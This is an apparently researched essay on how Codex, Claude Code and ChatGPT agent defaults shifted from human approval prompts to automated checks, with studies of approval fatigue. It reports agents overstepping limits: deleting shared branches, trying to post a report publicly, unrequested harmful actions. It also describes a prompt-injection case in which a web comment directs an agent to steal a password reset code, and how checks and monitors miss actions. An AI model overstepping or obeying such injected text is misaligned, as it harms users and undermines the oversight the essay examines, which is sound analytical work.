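OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The feature doesn't enlarge the sandbox, but it loosens control for people who used to approve each request, because Codex can now leave the sandbox without a human decision. It tightens control for people who used Full Access. The overall effect depends on how many people come from each group, which OpenAI has not published.

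OpenAI's own settings for Codex are stricter than the most permissive ones it sells. OpenAI (2026) reports that it uses Auto-review internally but does not give Codex open-ended internet access. Codex can reach expected sites, cannot reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees cannot override the published configuration, which does not permit Full Access.

Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day merit the same permissions as employees. They list this under "far future" and add in a footnote that this might mean late 2026.

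### The defaults in 2026

The defaults had not moved that far. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives them as they stood in June 2026:

- Cloud tasks have internet access during setup and lose it when the agent starts, unless the user has switched it on for that environment. OpenAI also removes stored secrets before the agent starts, so an agent that does go online has less to leak.
- On a user's computer, commands have no network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. Codex cannot change its own settings folder inside the project.
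- If the project has no version control, which would make mistakes easy to undo, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.
- Approval requests go to the user. Auto-review is optional.
- Web search is on, but it draws on an index kept by OpenAI and does not open live pages. Choosing Full Access switches the search to live results as well.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described the local sandbox as a set of file and network limits under the user's control. Release notes from the same month, collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), include changes that tightened or repaired those limits. One stopped unattended runs from loading a project's own configuration in folders the user had not marked as trusted. Another fixed a fault that had caused some tasks to lose their sandbox restrictions, which shows that limits can also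 loosen by accident, without a decision that anyone could review.

### Installing one package

Suppose Codex is halfway through a task and finds that the project needs a package nobody installed. What happens next depends on the setting.

| Setting | What Codex can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud at launch, May 2025 | The download fails. The user must add the package to the setup and run the task again. | OpenAI |
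| Cloud, access off (the default since June 2025) | The download fails, but the user can switch access on. | The user |
| Cloud, "Common dependencies" | It downloads the package from a listed site and cannot reach unlisted ones. | The user, once for the environment |
| Cloud, unrestricted | It downloads the package from any site and can contact any other. | The user, once for the environment |
| Local, default | It asks for approval to go online. | The user, at each request |
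| Local, Auto-review | It asks the reviewing agent. | A second AI agent |
| Local, Full Access | It installs the package without asking. | The user, in advance |

Even the local default depends on Codex identifying why a download failed. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, preserves an OpenAI code change that describes a test in which Codex tried to install a small package called anyhow. The sandbox blocked the connection, and Codex could wrongly treat the error as a temporary network fault and never ask for approval. OpenAI rewrote the instructions so that Codex would treat such errors as a reason to ask. Approval can also cover more than a download. According to the system cards, users can approve a blocked command to run entirely outside the sandbox.

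In June 2025, OpenAI made the cloud limit optional, so anyone who left the settings alone kept the protection they had at launch. If OpenAI had removed the limit, the download would have worked for everyone, including people who had never heard of prompt injection. Cloud Codex's default was as restricted in mid-2026 as on its first day, but the most access a user could allow went from none to the entire internet in 18 days.

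The cloud setting also applies to the whole environment rather than a single task, so a user who allows full internet access to install one package leaves it open for the next task, which may need no packages. Yu and colleagues measured this kind of leftover permission within a single job. A narrower fix is to add the missing package in the setup script, so that the agent can keep working offline.

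## Claude Code from asking before every action to an automatic check

Codex can run commands on a user's computer without asking, as long as they stay inside its sandbox. When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, the main protection was instead that the developer had to approve each file change and command. In August 2026, Anthropic switched subscribers on several plans to an automated check that makes most of those decisions, unless they had chosen another setting.

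### Approval prompts and the ways around them

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude Code's original default as "purposefully conservative". A developer who asks Claude to fix a failing test might have to approve running the test, editing a file and running the test again. These approvals let the developer stop a mistake before it happens, but the developer can't leave a long task to run unattended.

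Users can make the prompts rarer by answering one with "Yes, and don't ask again". How much that answer covers depends on the type of tool, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Users can also write their own rules, such as a narrow one that allows a single test command or a broad one that allows every command beginning with "python". The broad rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or contact a website. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands, and many of the rules were that broad, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

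An option called "dangerously-skip-permissions" removes nearly all the permission prompts. Anthropic's documentation advises using it only in an isolated environment, such as a container without internet access. The first time someone turns it on, they see a warning and must accept responsibility for what Claude does. Later sessions skip the warning. A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode. In this mode, Claude Code still asks before a few actions, such as deleting the user's home folder, but Anthropic has since added a setting with "even more dangerously" in its name that removes that prompt too.

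Anthropic also built a sandbox, but users have to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, that shows how these options differ. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same project). Claude found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Under the original default, the user would have seen the command and could have refused it. A broad saved rule or the skip-all option could have let it through. A sandbox with no network access would have stopped it, but would also have blocked every legitimate use of the server. Auto mode blocks it because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

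### From preview to default in 143 days

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, an administrator had to approve it before anyone in the organisation could use it, and developers then had to turn it on themselves.

Anthropic widened access over the next few months. Max subscribers got auto mode in April with the release of Opus 4.7, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced it for the cheaper Pro plan. In June, Anthropic offered it to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, provided they set a switch first. By July 10 it was generally available. Anthropic also dropped the extra steps, removing the special start-up option in the spring and the cloud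 customers' switch over the summer.

In early July, Anthropic renamed the ask-first mode from "default" to "Manual" (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). Settings files still accept "default" as a name for this mode, although it is no longer the default.

On August 7 Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Hall confirmed in *PSA* (2026) that the change took effect that day. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), people who had set their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and employer-set defaults did not change. The company also stopped counting the computing used by the check toward these subscribers' usage limits.

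As with OpenAI's optional Auto-review, whether auto mode loosens or tightens control depends on what a user did before. But a new default mainly affects people who never chose a setting. Someone who had made skipping all prompts their default could keep doing so, while a careful reviewer who had never opened the settings was switched to auto mode. The change did tighten control for the large group of users who had relied on saved rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so commands that had previously run unchecked were now checked.

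### What the check decides

Claude can read files and edit project files without a review, since developers can usually undo edits through version control. The check reviews most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing a live service or sending confidential data to an outsider. It normally lets Claude install packages that the project already lists.

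Auto mode's rules have changed since March. At launch, Anthropic listed pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the version the rest of the team builds on, among the actions auto mode would block. The current documentation lists it among the actions allowed by default, unless the content breaks another rule. The setting's name has not changed, so a user who compared only names would miss the looser rule.

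The check also applies the user's own instructions. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. To approve a blocked action, the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Anthropic designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of those actions, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

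When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Users can't change these limits. Approving the action in the prompt resumes auto mode. Users can also write a rule that always forces a prompt for particular commands.

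Nobody is there to answer a prompt when a program starts Claude Code unattended. In March, such a run ended once it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the action is still blocked, but Claude keeps working. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so users lose some chances to correct a misunderstanding as well as the chance to refuse an action.

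### The March advice and the August decision

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it recommended using the feature in isolated environments. It acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Auto mode was intended for people who were skipping all the prompts, and for tasks where approving each step wasn't worth the small gain in safety.

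The August announcement keeps the last warning and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It does not repeat the advice about isolated environments, advice that would have been hard to reconcile with the new default, which applies to ordinary laptops with personal files and passwords.

Anthropic had since improved the product by adding rules about where code and confidential data may go and by making the check test whether a command would destroy unsaved work. Auto mode had launched with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and by August users could run Opus 5.

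In Anthropic's own tests in both months, the check stopped most dangerous actions but missed some. Before the default changed, two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, also tested the check by attacking it, and it stopped the great majority of their attacks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is useful because it comes from people's actual work, but the users had chosen their own modes and may have given Claude different kinds of tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions. An AI model graded the harm, and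 all the data came from accounts that had agreed to share it.

The biggest change was in the standard Anthropic used to judge auto mode. In March, it compared auto mode with users who skipped every prompt and with users who reviewed each action carefully. In August, it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Auto mode did well by that standard because users approved nearly every prompt. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, people also caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic check did.

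Anthropic already knew in March that users approved almost every action. The August study measured how often they approved dangerous ones. Better rules and more tests strengthened the case for making the automatic check the default, but the check still misses some dangerous actions, so it could still be less safe for a user who reviews each action carefully. The argument for the new default therefore depends largely on comparing the check with the average user.

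That's a reasonable choice for a default, because holding auto mode to the standard of an ideal reviewer would protect nobody if hardly anyone reviews that way. But some people do, even if an average doesn't show it, and some of them had presumably kept the original default because it suited them. They got a notice and could switch back, but they had to act to keep a protection they already had.

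The August announcement also does not compare auto mode with other possible defaults. Anthropic could have turned on the sandbox and asked only when a command needed to leave it, much as Codex does. It could also have asked fewer, broader questions, since users rejected Claude's proposed plans far more often than its individual actions. Either option might have worked better than the old prompts.

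### The other Claude apps and enterprise customers

On October 22, Anthropic wrote at the top of the August post about Claude Code that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the apps, which run to November 12, have no entry for the change.

The new default also affects people who don't program. On September 16, Anthropic began offering the abilities of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work such as reports and spreadsheets, in any Claude conversation on the Pro and Max plans. About six weeks later, it began letting an automated check approve that agent's actions by default. After these two releases, someone who had used Claude to answer questions could end up with an agent that acted without asking. Anthropic had tested auto mode before the second release, but it noted that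 the data in its August post covered only Claude Code. It published no equivalent figures for the apps.

In the Chrome browser, permanent deletions, entering sensitive information and granting authorisations still require a person in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The guide prohibits Claude from making purchases or creating accounts. It advises users to watch Claude closely, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

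Defaults for enterprise customers differ by product. In August, Anthropic planned to extend the Claude Code default to them within about a month, after notifying their administrators. Anthropic's changelog records the change on September 28, 52 days after the announcement. In the Claude apps, most new enterprise tasks still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

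| Product and customers | How new work starts if nobody has chosen a mode |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Pro, Max and Team | Auto mode, since August 14 |
| Claude Code, Enterprise, API and cloud services | Auto mode, since late September |
| Claude Code, organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law | Manual approval |
| Claude Code, unattended runs | Manual approval, so Claude Code refuses actions that nobody has approved in advance |
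| Most Claude apps, Pro, Max and Team | Auto mode, rolling out since late October |
| Claude apps, Enterprise | Manual approval, except in the Cowork side panel in Chrome |

Anthropic has also reversed a change to a default. On September 29, it made some unattended runs start in auto mode, including those on outside cloud services, but a later version returned them to manual approval.

Enterprise administrators have two settings for the apps. One lets members choose automatic approval, and the other lets new tasks start with it. Both are on unless an administrator turns them off. On Enterprise plans, the second setting currently affects only the Chrome side panel. Anthropic has promised to email administrators before it changes the default elsewhere. An organisation that ignores the email will probably move to automatic approval, because the setting that permits it is already on.

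### What Anthropic disclosed and what it stood to gain

Anthropic disclosed much more about the August change than Microsoft did about Bing Chat's turn limits or OpenAI did about internet access in Codex. It explained its reasons, published test data and brought in outside testers. Subscribers got a week's notice and could return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut or a saved setting. Administrators could set a default for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Anthropic can also disable auto mode from its own servers, which returns new sessions to manual approval and lets the company reverse the change quickly if something goes wrong.

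Still, Anthropic chose the tests, commissioned the outside work and decided what result was good enough. It published its standard, the average user, together with the results, so outsiders could not know beforehand what finding would have stopped the change. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. Willison also planned to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the leading models were so good at finding ways through firewalls.

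Anthropic had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The company wrote that auto mode made it more practical to leave models such as Opus 5 running for hours, and longer runs mean more use of the models it sells. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review as a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also reported that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Those users had chosen to adopt auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for someone without a stake in the result to repeat the safety tests, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

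Anthropic changed other permissions around the same time. In the week of the August announcement, it let Claude Code sessions send messages to one another and removed a cap of 200 helper agents per session. It extended the check to those messages and kept limits on how many helpers could run at once. But the dated evidence in the announcement comes from May to July, before these changes. In November, Anthropic let add-ons that Claude writes for Claude Code turn on in auto mode without asking the user. That month it also tightened auto mode for some users who had turned off data reporting, so that actions Anthropic's servers could not check would need approval or would not run. The changelog lists these changes by release, with no assessment of their combined effect.

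## What users do with approval prompts

An approval prompt protects a user only if the user reads it. Anthropic defended auto mode in Claude Code largely by comparing it with what people did when Claude asked them for approval, so the strength of that defence depends on how well that behaviour has been measured. The measurements also capture a loosening that doesn't appear in release notes, because the company has changed nothing. When a user stops reading prompts, or saves a rule that answers them in advance, the agent acts with less checking.

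### Approvals, refusals and saved rules

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. The company did not explain the difference. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have made fewer objectionable requests. The people who still saw prompts after auto mode arrived may also have differed from earlier users.

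Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for individual commands. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. It does show that users will say no when they have an opinion. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject one just to ask for a revision, so even a very careful user would probably reject more plans than commands.

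Many users had arranged to see fewer prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had their own rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules with much the same effect. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. At some point, 62% of users had either turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

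These figures are better evidence that people find prompts a burden than the approval rate is, because users have to take a deliberate step to avoid prompts. That step isn't necessarily careless, since a developer working in a disposable container could sensibly turn prompts off. Anthropic did not report how many of the sessions without prompts ran in such containers.

### Why a 97% approval rate settles little

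A very high approval rate may mean that users have learned when they can trust the agent, or that they have stopped checking its requests. The rate alone is not enough to tell which, because it depends on how many of the requests were dangerous.

Suppose Claude Code shows 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. That 1% is an assumption for the sake of the example. At 97% approval, a user refuses 30 of the 1,000, and three very different users could all do that:

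| User | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Skims | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | Fewer than 1, on average | About 30 | 97% |

A careful user and one who refuses at random can have the same approval rate. The careful user refuses 20 requests from Claude that are harmless but unwanted, such as an edit to the wrong file. The user who refuses at random lets nearly every dangerous request through.

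A user's approval rate proves that they approved dangerous requests only if there were more dangerous requests than refusals. If 50 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a user who refused 30 must have approved at least 20 dangerous ones. If only one were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user could approve 99.9%. Auto-review, the automated reviewer in Codex, also allowed 99% of the requests in OpenAI's sample, although it refused most of the dangerous actions in tests.

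To separate trust from inattention, someone has to know which requests were dangerous. The simplest way to know is to plant them.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

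The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, or 116. The testers caught only 6 of those, so asking them to double-check whatever auto mode allowed would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

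Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in a coding agent. But Anthropic did not report how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If the timing wasn't random, testers who clicked through quickly may have made up more of the late group, which would exaggerate the decline. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of them early on, before they had much time to tire.

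It is unclear how well the result applies to developers at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a vendor's test environment could be harmed. Someone whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompts. The testers also had a coding task to do, which gave them a reason to keep going. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the commands were not subtle. Anthropic's article describes the participants as professional testers, while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them "paid developers", so it is unclear how many had the experience to recognise a dangerous command.

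The choice of commands probably also favoured auto mode. Anyone with the right knowledge can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text, but many real mistakes are dangerous only because the user wanted something else. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they have agreed to, and some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused them. The testers were working on someone else's project, so they had little chance to use this kind of knowledge.

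People did far better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

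Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire, and overreach was common enough that they could learn to expect it. Some approvals were also reasonable. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but the gap between 59.6% and 13.6% is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's figure as a fixed measure of human attention.

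### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic avoided the artificial setting by comparing flagged sessions from real use. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, and auto mode also did better at every other level Anthropic tested.

But these users were not randomly assigned to a mode. A developer might choose manual approval because the work involves a live database, and then have more serious accidents than someone who uses auto mode on a hobby project. The bias could also run the other way if people gave auto mode their longest and most ambitious tasks. Manual sessions can also include commands that a saved rule let through, so some of the harmful actions may never have appeared in a prompt.

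Comparing only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, including 24 that involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. There is no sign that flagging differed this much, but Anthropic did not publish the totals that would rule it out. Even a fair comparison of harm could not show whether people in manual mode had read the prompts they approved.

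### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The best evidence that people keep paying attention comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which appeared a month before auto mode. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

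Anthropic concludes that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each step in advance and can correct Claude by refusing an approval prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but there are other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval by default at the time, so part of the shift may be people finding the settings they had wanted all along. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, so comparing them with beginners does not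 prove that individuals changed.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other common reasons were having enough help to continue alone, wanting to take the next step personally, and changing the requirements. Stopping a dangerous command was not a category, although some corrections may have done that. A user can closely follow whether the work is going well and still miss one bad command among hundreds. An interruption may also come too late, since a deletion can finish before anyone reacts, whereas an approval prompt appears before the action.

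### What developers report about themselves

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 practitioners who had experience with AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

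Most users did not treat all requests alike, though. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Learned trust should produce this kind of selective attention. But care also depended on circumstances unrelated to risk. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver a piece of work said they read nothing and only tested the result. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against systems that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, since someone who clicked "allow" fifty times may have been tired or in a hurry.

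Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found less evidence of selective care. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was nearly the same, 61%, among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote. Developers will have to answer for that code, but checking it may not reveal that a command has leaked a password.

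The developers were somewhat more careful where the danger was obvious. Only 21% often approved requests to read secrets and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to reach the internet, outside services or connected tools. But internet access also lets an agent send those secrets to a stranger, so people may be judging requests by how alarming they look. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

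Wu and colleagues offer a possible defence of these developers, who may be watching the agent work instead of studying each request. More than half said they watched its output and intervened when needed. They intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Wu and colleagues also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

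Volunteers in both surveys described their own habits, and people may well overestimate how careful they are. In Yan's experiment, participants reported feeling highly in control under every arrangement, including the one where they blocked the least.

### Learned trust or lost attention

Users can reasonably trust an agent more, and check it less, as it makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People's permission choices are also fairly consistent. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what data they would let an AI agent share in various imagined situations, and could then predict their choices with 85.1% accuracy, which would not be possible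 if people had answered at random. But habitual choices are predictable too, and people's considered answers in a study may differ from what they click on the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

A related task, reviewing code that AI agents submit to public projects, provides some evidence that people pay less attention over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while the average number of line-specific comments fell by 22%. The submissions had not become smaller, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

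Yu and colleagues think that habit explains rising approval better than justified trust, because reviewers who came to approve more also commented less. But reviewers often comment to point out faults, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, even from people who read every line. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. They also found that the median time before a review came in rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that a growing backlog was pushing people to hurry.

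Learned trust and lost attention can also have the same cause. Someone who sees an agent make hundreds of harmless requests learns that the agent is usually reliable, and also that reading the next request is usually a waste of time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents involving AI agents, including some in which supervision had lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. If trust were well placed, people would relax over harmless requests but still catch dangerous ones, and most of the testers failed to catch the planted commands. Lost attention therefore seems to explain better how people handle individual prompts, though the size of the problem in real work remains unknown. Learned trust fits better with how experienced users supervise a whole task.

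Some prompts would defeat even an attentive reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files.

The 2026 paper reports that in 80 of the cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, and even a careful user can't tell from the prompt what that code will do.

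### Whether different prompts would help

In a small test in Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer harmless requests were no better at blocking dangerous ones. An automated reviewer handled 8 of the 18 actions for this group and left the other 10 to them, including all 7 that overreached. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% among people who saw every prompt. The session took only about 11 minutes, however, so fewer prompts might still help over a working day.

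Letting people decide in advance worked even less well. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, they blocked only 39.6% of overreaching actions. Yan concludes that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but only postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes.

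Showing people the effects of an action may be more promising. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The researchers suggest that such a list gives people something concrete to check. A prompt could do the same by listing the files a command would delete or the address it would send data to. The researchers leave it to future experiments to test whether this would lead to better decisions or only to more confident ones.

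## From ChatGPT agent to dots: limits OpenAI said it might revisit

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025 with three limits that it said it might revisit. Watch Mode, a safeguard against inattentive users, paused the agent on sensitive websites if the user left the conversation. OpenAI also restricted what the agent's command line could download and switched off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on assistants that start out with ChatGPT's memory and keep working while the user is away.

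ChatGPT agent replaced Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, and had many more tools. Besides a browser, it had a command line and could read accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and larger audience raised the overall risk. It also expected to keep adjusting "the amount of oversight required from the user", so readers could tell that the launch limits were provisional.

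### What each limit protected against

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example of the main danger. A user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching restaurants, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to get a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website.

Watch Mode made it more likely that a user would notice the agent doing something it shouldn't. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. A user who saw the agent open a password reset email while looking for restaurants could stop it. But the software could check only that the user was present and active, not that they were following what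 happened on the screen.

Watch Mode also applied only to the visual browser. Some unattended work was possible from the start, because the agent could summarise an inbox through a connected account instead of the browser, and users could schedule a finished task to repeat, such as a report every Monday morning.

Stolen data could also get out through the command line. OpenAI limited the command line's network access to GET requests for images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics, so the agent could not simply run a command that posted the reset code to a stranger's server. An image's address can still carry private text, as in the attacks on ChatGPT's download tool, but OpenAI also used monitors and filters.

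Switching off memory reduced what an attacker could steal. ChatGPT's memory may hold, for example, details about a user's health or debts from an unrelated conversation months ago. With memory off, the attacker behind the malicious comment could reach only what was available in the current task.

OpenAI wrote that any change to Watch Mode would depend on its other safeguards and on what it learned from people's use of the agent. It listed no such factors for the command line or memory, and said only, "We may revisit this in the future."

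### The agent's test results

The system card compares ChatGPT agent with Operator on several tests. The results show why OpenAI wanted limits that didn't depend on the model's judgement.

| What the model did correctly | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
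| Resisted theft of data it would first have to fetch | 67% | 75% |
| Asked the user before actions that required confirmation | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% | 98% |

ChatGPT agent was better than Operator at ignoring stray instructions but slightly worse at protecting data. The dinner attack resembles the test with the 67% result, because the agent has to go and find the reset code. The model failed a third of those tests. These prompt injection tests covered the model without the monitors, the filters or Watch Mode, so the complete product should have done better. Still, the failure rate is a good reason to limit what data the model can reach and how it can send that data out.

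OpenAI also trained the agent to ask before taking actions with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI thought the 91.0% figure understated the agent's performance, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. For the most serious actions, the agent asked 100% of the time before completing financial transactions or changing who could access a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. OpenAI did not give the number of test cases.

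The agent was supposed to refuse account transfers even if the user wanted one. It failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 2% for the o3 version of Operator. Asking the user to confirm a transfer would add little protection, since someone who had requested it would probably approve it.

### Whether the comparison with dots is fair

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. The agent's help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work, a July 2026 product for subscribers that carries out whole tasks. The page still lists Watch Mode among the agent's safeguards, so that limit probably stayed in place until OpenAI withdrew the product.

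Work is therefore the closest match for ChatGPT agent. Dots differ more from it, because they can take on continuing responsibilities and act before the user asks. People who create a dot know it is supposed to work alone. Dots also have newer models and safeguards that ChatGPT agent lacked, so a limit that made sense in 2025 might be unnecessary now.

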